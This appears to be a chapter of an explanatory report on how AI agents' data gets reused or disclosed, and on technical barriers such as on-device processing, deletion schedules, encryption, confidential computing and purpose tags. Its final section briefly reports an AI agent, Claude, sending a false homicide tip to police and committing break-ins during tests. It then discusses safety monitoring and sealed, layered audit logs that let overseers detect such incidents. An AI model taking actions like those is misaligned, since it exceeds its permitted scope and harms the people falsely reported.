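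The genetic testing company 23andMe tested these protections in March 2025, when it filed for bankruptcy holding data on about 15 million customers. The company had already warned in its policy that personal data could be sold in a bankruptcy. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the officials overseeing the case that any buyer should be bound by the company's privacy promises. More than two dozen states sued, arguing that the company needed each customer's express consent to sell genetic data. The court appointed an ombudsman. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but TTAM, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won with an offer of $305 million. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. The judge approved the sale that June over the remaining states' objections.

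Customers kept the terms they had signed up to, a better result than many had feared, but largely because of publicity and a buyer with personal reasons to protect the company's reputation. About 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data by then, which they could do because they knew the company had their DNA. If the maker of Helen's robot went bankrupt, the robot's floor plans and video might go to a buyer without national news coverage, and Paul would not know there was anything to delete.

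### What companies have paid

The table lists some of the larger and smaller payments in cases about reusing or keeping data.

| Company and year | What regulators objected to | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2022 | Using security details to target ads | $150 million |
| Meta, in Ireland, 2023 | Personalizing Facebook and Instagram ads without a valid legal ground | €390 million |
| Amazon, 2023 | Keeping children's Alexa recordings and failing to honor parents' deletion requests | $25 million |
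| 1Health.io, 2023 | Applying looser sharing terms to old customers, and lax security | $75,000 |
| Meta, in Texas, 2024 | Running face recognition on uploaded photos without consent | $1.4 billion |
| Healthline, 2025 | Sharing article titles that suggested a diagnosis, among other violations | $1.55 million |

Most of these sums are small for the companies that paid them. Twitter's payment came to about a dollar for each person who had supplied a phone number or email address, or 11 days of its 2021 revenue. Amazon's equaled about 26 minutes of its 2022 revenue, though most of that revenue had nothing to do with Alexa. The GDPR allows much larger fines, up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for breaches of the regulation's basic principles, but regulators rarely come near the maximum.

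General Motors has agreed to pay the states more than 11 times what it earned from Verisk and LexisNexis, but even a penalty of that size can fail to deter reuse. A company that anticipated such a penalty would expect to lose money only if it thought the chance of paying it was above about 9%. The chance is probably lower for a company that connects agent logs to its own ad system, because nobody receives a letter about an insurance premium that could alert them to the reuse.

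The law seems to affect what large companies attempt. When Meta began using AI conversations to choose ads, it left out the EU, most likely because of the GDPR. It also shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, the year a court approved a $650 million settlement in Illinois, where the law lets individuals sue over biometric data. The threat of mass lawsuits may deter companies more than a regulator with a small staff does, but the FTC's rules and most of California's privacy law don't let individuals sue.

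The FTC can also order a company to delete what it built from misused data. It did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Everalbum paid no fine but had to destroy the resulting models and algorithms. This remedy removes the benefit of the reuse, whatever the company's size. It would be hard to apply to an assistant with a billion users, because it would take the product away from them too. A regulator would probably settle for less.

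## Technical barriers to reuse

The FTC could make Everalbum destroy its face recognition models only after the company had misused its customers' photos. Engineers can act earlier by designing an agent so that its maker never holds the data or cannot read it. Such a barrier also works against people who break no law, such as a detective with a valid warrant. It usually makes the agent less capable or leaves its maker without the means to find out what went wrong.

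### Processing on the device

On-device processing runs on the user's own phone, computer or robot, so the raw data never reaches the company. Helen's robot could fetch the letter from her kitchen table this way. Its software would turn each camera picture into a position and a list of obstacles, use them to choose the next step, and overwrite the picture a few seconds later. The company might receive only a message that the errand had ended.

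If a home robot processed its video on the device and kept only the last few seconds, its maker would have no video to train on, sell, give to the police or surrender to a court. Detectives could still get a warrant for the robot itself, but they would have to come to the house for it and would find only those few seconds.

An agent that processes all its data on the device is less capable, because the best models run on servers with far more memory and power than a robot or phone has. It has to use a smaller model that makes more mistakes, and its engineers don't get the recordings that would show why. Splitting the work between the device and a server avoids some of these problems. A home robot could process the video itself and send a larger model on the company's servers a single written question, such as which of three envelopes comes from a clinic. The company would learn about the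 envelopes but not who was on the sofa.

A booking agent gains less from running locally, because it does most of its work on other companies' websites. If the model ran on Helen's laptop, the clinic would still have her name and the insurer would still record her visit. But no company would hold a single log that combines her calendar, email, claims and refused appointments.

### Google's location history

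Google has run the largest test of moving data off a company's servers. According to Resch's *Beyond Geofence Warrants*, its Location History database covered about 592 million accounts in 2018. Google had to search all of them to answer a single geofence warrant, the kind at issue in *Chatrie*. In December 2023 it announced that it would move the histories to users' phones. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court that by July 2025 it had deleted or moved all the Location History data on its servers, and that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

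After the deletion, Google could answer only warrants for which it had already set data aside, because police had served them or asked it to preserve the records beforehand. Google had also raised legal objections to more than 3,000 warrants since 2022, and in over 2,500 cases the police never replied. One warrant, which the government withdrew, would have exposed more than a thousand people at a funeral at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. But every objection required a lawyer at Google to read the warrant and decide to resist it, and the company could have stopped resisting at any time.

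Police can still find out where Helen has been if they get a warrant for her phone, but they can no longer ask Google who was near a burned building. The change therefore protects people whom nobody suspects and leaves police a way to investigate a suspect, which is roughly the distinction that critics of reverse searches want courts to make. It also makes some crimes harder to solve. In the Virginia robbery, police had no suspect until Google's data led them to Chatrie. The data could also mislead police. Resch describes how Arizona police jailed Jorge Molina for six days after a geofence warrant placed his account near a killing. Another man had been using an old phone of Molina's that was still logged in to the account.

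Police can also run a reverse search through a *tower dump*, in which phone companies list every device that connected to certain cell towers during a set period. Resch reports that a tower dump in a Nevada double murder covered 1,686 people, and that one in a New Jersey robbery and sexual assault covered 10,477, of whom 10,474 had no part in the crime. The Nevada judge found the search unconstitutional but admitted the evidence. Crocker (2026) announced in *We're Asking the Ninth Circuit to Hold Reverse Location Warrants Categorically Unconstitutional* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the ACLU had asked a federal appeals court to rule out such warrants in the Nevada case.

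Federal agencies can also buy location data that phone apps send to advertising networks. US Customs and Border Protection bought this data from December 2018 to September 2023 and drew boundaries around places of interest, much as a geofence warrant does. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract that included a similar tool.

Resch's conclusion that reverse searches "migrated" when Google closed its database is only partly right. Tower dumps are older than geofence warrants, and the border agency was buying data while Google was still answering warrants. It is unclear how much police work has moved from geofence warrants to these methods. Any work that moved to tower dumps may expose more bystanders, because a tower locates a phone far less precisely than Location History did.

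Some users lost data they wanted. Google warns on its help page for moving the data that anything older than the user's chosen deletion limit is permanently lost. Backup is optional, and users have to turn it on for each device. A 9to5Google writer missed the cutoff and lost the record of old road trips. Google's servers may also hold other kinds of location data. When Google announced the change, EPIC noted in *Bloomberg Law* (2023) that the company's terms let it collect location from searches and other apps even if a user turns Location History off.

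### Blurring and event records

Some agents have to send pictures to the company, for example because engineers use street video to improve a robotaxi. Before the car saves a frame, its software can detect faces and license plates and overwrite those pixels. The driving software can still briefly use the sharp picture to tell whether a pedestrian has noticed the car.

The detectors used to blur faces in video miss some of them. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the faces in each frame, and a camera records Helen at ten frames a second while she waits ten seconds at a crossing. On average, the detector would miss her in one of the 100 frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one sharp picture of her remains is about 63%. Software can lower this chance by tracking her from frame to frame and covering the spot where her face should be, even when the detector finds nothing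 there.

When a company blurs its images matters as much as how accurately it blurs them. If it keeps the sharp originals and blurs only the copies it hands out, the police can ask for the originals. If it blurs at capture, nobody can recover the faces, including those of criminals. A car that blurred every plate could never identify a hit-and-run driver. Blurring faces at capture would also hide where people are looking, which is a useful clue to whether they are about to step off the curb. Blurring narrows all four routes but closes none of them, because a coat and a front door can still identify someone.

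A robot can also save events instead of images. Helen's robot might store "10:42, object 0.6 meters ahead, stopped" and discard the picture that showed her pill packets. After the robot knocked over the kettle, an engineer could tell from the event log that it had detected no obstacle, but not whether steam had hidden the kettle from the camera.

Storing event records instead of raw recordings protects people only if the events reveal little of interest. A license plate reader turns a picture into a line of text, and that text lets an officer search thousands of camera networks at once. Similarly, a robot that stored "Paul arrived, 18:05" every evening would hold much less data than one that stored video, but a lawyer who wanted to know where Paul spent his evenings could find the answer much faster.

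### The arithmetic of deletion

A company can limit how much data it stores by deleting records on a schedule. If an agent saves the same number of records every day and the company deletes each one after a fixed period, the total stops growing once deletions begin, because the company then deletes as many records each day as the agent adds.

Stock = records per day × days kept

An agent that saves 30 screenshots a day will have 2,700 in storage if each is kept for 90 days, but only 60 if each is kept for two. The shorter period reduces what a detective or a buyer could obtain, and it doesn't change how the agent works during a task.

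The formula holds only if the retention period starts when the agent takes the screenshot. In the agent mode that OpenAI has withdrawn, it started only when the user deleted the chat. At 30 screenshots a day, someone who never deleted anything would have had 10,950 after a year, and the number would have kept growing. Temporary modes start the period automatically, but its length varies. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Perplexity keeps an incognito thread for one day, Gemini a temporary chat for three, and Claude an incognito chat for 30. At the same rate, those periods would leave 30, 90 and 900 records.

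Deletion leaves only recent data available through all four routes, but it can also destroy evidence that people want. The detective in the Chandler hit-and-run got a warrant 25 days after the crash. If Waymo had kept data for only two days, it would have had nothing to send. Deletion also affects users, since an agent cannot explain last month's booking once the log is gone.

A preservation order makes a short retention period less effective, because the agent keeps adding records while the company deletes none. Over 100 days, the data held under a two-day retention period would grow from 60 screenshots to 3,060, and the data held under a 90-day period would grow from 2,700 to 5,700. The company would then hold more than half as much data under the shorter period as under the longer one, up from one forty-fifth before the order.

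In 2025, the court order in the New York Times case required OpenAI to keep chats that consumers had deleted. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that the order did not affect developers with a *zero data retention* agreement, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. The order also left out Enterprise and Edu accounts, whose chats OpenAI does store, so the protection came partly from the order's scope. Zero retention still gives a company a much better argument against such an order, because it can say that it has nothing to preserve and would have to build new storage to comply.

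### Memories and model weights

Agent memory makes deletion harder because it spreads information from one record into others. Suppose Helen's agent records in March that Paul drives her to appointments and in April that he is free on Tuesdays. In May it combines the two facts into "book Helen's appointments on Tuesdays". If Helen then deletes the March chat, the software has to identify that the May memory partly came from it, and either delete that memory or rebuild it from the April chat alone. If the company has already deleted the April chat on schedule, the memory can't be rebuilt.

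Designers can attach a list of sources to each memory, so that deleting a chat also deletes the memories that came from it. The list is sensitive too, because it can reveal that an ordinary preference came from a medical booking. A stricter option is for the agent to remember less. One of the prototypes in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* let the user discard each session when it ended, keep an archive that the agent would not consult, or keep the transcripts but never let the agent build a profile from them. With the strictest setting, someone who had mentioned being vegetarian on a tight budget would have to say so again when asking about restaurants in a later session.

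Deleting data from a trained model is harder still. Training on a conversation changes a huge number of the model's weights, its internal numbers, by tiny amounts, and later training changes the same weights again. No weight stores only Helen's data, so an engineer cannot remove her data by finding and deleting particular weights. Yet a model can still reproduce text that it saw rarely, such as an insurance policy number. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (Xu and Li, 2026) cites research showing that language models memorize and regenerate sensitive data, especially rare identifiers.

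The sure way to remove data from a trained model is to train it again without the data, which is very expensive for a large model. A cheaper method divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a smaller model on each and combines their answers, so that only one model has to be retrained after a deletion. But if 100 randomly chosen people ask for deletion, there is about an 89% chance that their requests affect all 20 parts. Each small model also performs worse because it has learned from less data. Companies can instead train the model further to suppress the information, or filter its answers. A filter can hide Helen's policy number from other users, but the number is still in the model's weights.

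People seem to want help cleaning up data they have already shared, which is the hardest kind to clean up. Xu and Li showed 116 Americans nine ideas for AI tools that manage privacy, and the three favorites all dealt with data of this kind. Such a tool could ask a hundred apps to delete a user's old posts, but it could not remove what a company's model had already learned from them. To keep a conversation out of a model, the user has to opt out before training begins.

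### Storage the company cannot read

A company can also hold data without being able to read it. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can unscramble it. If the key stays on the user's devices, the company cannot use the file. When people back up their location history with Google, the backup is encrypted end to end, according to Resch, so that nobody else, including Google, can read it.

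User-held keys block all four routes, but only for the content of the data. Google cannot mine the backup for advertising, and it could give the police only scrambled text, even under a warrant. The company still knows whose account it is, how big the file is and when the user last updated it. A user who loses the key also loses the data, because the company cannot recover it.

Encryption works for a location diary because Google only has to store it. Helen's booking agent has to read the referral letter to learn which specialist she needs, so some computer must hold the letter in plain text at that moment. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company can copy the text while the model works on it, even if the stored log is encrypted.

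*Confidential computing* is an attempt to close this gap. The server's processor decrypts the data inside a protected area that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending anything, the user's device asks for an *attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software running there. The device sends the data only if that software is on a list it trusts.

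Apple's Private Cloud Compute, in use since 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software Apple has published can read it. The servers delete the data after answering, and Apple gave its administrators no tool for looking inside them while they run. Security researchers can inspect the published software to check whether it does what Apple promises.

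The system would protect Helen's letter from Apple's staff, but users still have to trust Apple, which designs the phone, the servers and the check that connects them. Apple could also publish a new version that kept copies, and phones would accept it, although researchers would have a chance to notice. The hardware can fail too. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protected modes. They needed physical access to the machines, which is hard for an outside thief to get but which the company that owns them already has.

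An agent also needs to remember things between tasks and to act for the user, and Private Cloud Compute does not provide either by itself. The servers delete the agent's memory after each task, so its designers would have to keep the memories on the user's phone and send the relevant ones each time. Once the agent submits the booking form, Northgate Clinic has Helen's details in its own system, however well Apple's servers protected them on the way.

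### Purpose tags and the people who control them

A company that holds readable data can use *purpose-based access control* to restrict what its own staff and programs do with it. Each record has a list of allowed purposes, and each request must include a purpose. A gateway refuses the request if its purpose isn't on the record's list.

The screenshots of Helen's insurance claims might carry the tag "booking", and the list of the agent's actions the tags "booking" and "fault repair". An engineer investigating a wrong booking would then have access to the list but not the screenshots. The advertising system would have access to neither. The restrictions can also make the agent harder to repair, because the fault may lie in a screenshot that the engineer is not allowed to see.

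A gateway that accepts whatever purpose the requester types would fail as badly as the reason field in plate-reader searches. It can do better by checking facts, for example by requiring an open complaint about this booking. If an engineer exports the records to a test database, as Digi did with its customers' details, the tags protect the copy only if the export includes them and the test database also checks them.

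The worst weakness of purpose tags is that somebody has to be able to edit them. Suppose a company with ten million users decides to sell advertising based on agent logs. An administrator adds "advertising" to the default list, and that one-line change applies to every user. The gateway then approves every request from the advertising system, and its records show no violations because the new tags permit the use. Purpose tags therefore stop curious or careless employees but not management. They also do nothing against a warrant, since a judge is not bound by the company's labels.

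Requiring a second person to approve changes to the tags would help against a rogue administrator, but not against a manager who can instruct both people. A public history of the changes would be more useful. It would not stop the manager either, but reporters and regulators could see when "advertising" was added. Unnoticed change is central to Koops's definition of function creep, and a public history is one of the few technical measures that make such changes noticeable.

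### Privacy preferences for agents

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* proposes letting users decide what the tags allow. Users would control whether an agent may be present, what it collects, what happens to the data, whether the agent stays after the task, and which decisions it may make alone. By default, data could be used only for the task, but users could make separate exceptions for advertising, analytics, training, sharing and review by human staff.

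Agents would send the user's privacy preferences along with the data. When Helen's agent passed her dates to a clinic's agent, the message would also include her refusal to let her data be used for advertising or training. The proposal is based on Global Privacy Control, a signal that a browser sends to tell websites not to sell or share the user's data. California will require browsers to offer such a signal from 2027. Preferences are harder to pass on between agents because a request can go through several companies the user has never heard of. The two main protocols for connecting agents to tools and to one another have no field for privacy preferences, so the proposal puts them in a general-purpose field.

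In one of eight prototypes built to test preferences that limit data sharing, a patient asks what a blood pressure reading means. Without any preferences set, the conversation also goes to an analytics log, a training dataset and a drug company's advertising platform. Turning the preferences on stops all three transfers without changing the patient's answer. This is good evidence that many secondary uses contribute nothing to the task.

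Another prototype shows the limits of such barriers. An agent researches a phone on eight technology sites, and each site that honors the user's preference stops logging the visit. The agent's provider still records which sites the agent called, in what order and with what questions. This log, the most complete record of what the user wanted to know, is "basically unchanged".

Nobody has tested whether commercial agents would obey such signals. The prototypes show that obeying them is feasible, but the researchers wrote the prototypes to comply. In October 2026 the researchers also audited 30 AI products from 18 companies, using the companies' documentation, so they could check which controls exist but not whether they work. Only 14 of 29 products offered an opt-out from sale or sharing for advertising, 7 of 29 offered one from analytics or product improvement, and 6 of 30 offered a way to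 refuse human review. The documentation stated the default for only 40% of the settings.

Two earlier signals for the web, the Platform for Privacy Preferences and Do Not Track, failed because nothing forced websites to respond to them. Global Privacy Control has done better because state attorneys general enforce it. A signal from an agent would need the same kind of enforcement, which would depend on someone being able to detect violations. Users can inspect their own computer to check an agent that runs on it, but if the agent runs on a company's servers, they have to trust the company.

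### Which barrier blocks which route

The table compares the barriers against the four routes.

| Barrier | Company's own new use | Voluntary disclosure | Sale | Compelled disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks demands to the company, but not a search of the device |
| Blurring at capture | Hides faces and plates only | Hides faces and plates only | Hides faces and plates only | Hides faces and plates only |
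| Event records | Leaves the events | Leaves the events | Leaves the events | Leaves the events |
| Scheduled deletion | Limits to recent data, but not memories or trained models | Limits to recent data | Limits to recent data, but not copies already sold | Limits to recent data until a preservation order |
| User-held keys | Blocks for content | Blocks for content | Blocks for content | Blocks for content, but not account details |
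| Confidential computing | Blocks unless the software changes | Blocks unless the software changes | Blocks unless the software changes | Blocks unless the software changes |
| Purpose tags | Stops staff, not management | Stops staff, not management | Stops staff, not management | No effect |
| Preference signals | Work if the company obeys | Work if the company obeys | Work if the company obeys | No effect |

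A company can change even the designs that best prevent reuse. Google could update Maps to upload location histories again, though it could not recover the histories it deleted in 2025. On-device processing and deletion therefore give lasting protection to past data, but they protect future data only as long as the company keeps using them, unless a law or a contract requires it to.

### The cost to safety investigations

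Technical barriers that stop detectives from accessing an agent's data also stop the people who investigate the agent's misbehavior. If Anthropic had kept data for only two days, it would probably have missed both Claude's false homicide tip and the break-ins during its tests.

AI companies have already begun to keep data they used to delete, to help them detect serious misuse. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. It then deletes them unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers look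 at one interaction at a time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both working on ways to monitor for safety while customers keep control of their data. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the data would stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls, and OpenAI would receive only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a similar option, to be introduced gradually from the fall of 2026, that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

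OpenAI announced its system before explaining how the software would check text that the company cannot read. The difficulty, as with any agent, is that a program needs access to the plain text at some point to check it. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it has a legal duty to report. The system is for businesses and developers, so Helen's ordinary ChatGPT account would not get it.

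The signal could also become a new route for function creep. Software that reports "possible cyberattack" today could report "asked about abortion" after an update, even if the customer's data never left the customer's servers. Customers could guard against this if the company published the full list of labels and had to announce any additions.

Another option is to seal the logs and open them only under set conditions, such as an injury, a complaint from the user or a court order about a named incident. The company should not hold the whole key, because it could then waive the conditions. Cryptographers solved this problem decades ago by dividing a key into shares. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis:

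y = k + ax

A key k can be split into three shares using the line y = k + ax, where a is a random number. The company receives the point at x = 1, an outside auditor the point at x = 2, and an independent trustee the point at x = 3. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. If k is 7 and a is 3, the shares are 10, 13 and 16. The company and the auditor can combine theirs to find that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its value at x = 0, the key, is 7. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

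With this arrangement, the company could not open Helen's log by itself to choose advertisements or share it informally with a detective. If the auditor and the trustee destroyed their shares after 90 days, every copy of the log would become unreadable, including any in forgotten backups. A judge could still order two of the holders to combine their shares and disclose the log. But an outside party would know about every opening and could refuse an improper one.

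Courts have used a simpler kind of seal on police data. Resch reports that a judge in an Illinois sex-trafficking case approved a tower dump covering five crime scenes on condition that investigators use only phone numbers that appeared at two or more of the scenes. An employee outside the investigation had to hold the remaining data, which the investigators could not see without another court order. This seal relied on people following instructions, but it shows that conditions can be specific enough for a judge to enforce.

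Somebody needs a reason to open a sealed log, but many incidents begin without any complaint. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, in which different people can see different amounts of detail. A thin, unsealed layer might record only that an agent submitted a form and to what kind of site. Had Anthropic's staff reviewed such a layer, the entry "form sent to a police website" during a test would have justified opening the full record. The designers would have to choose the categories with care, because in Helen's case an entry that read "form sent to a heart clinic" would reveal her illness without anyone opening the sealed record. The thin layer should probably distinguish only between government sites and all others.
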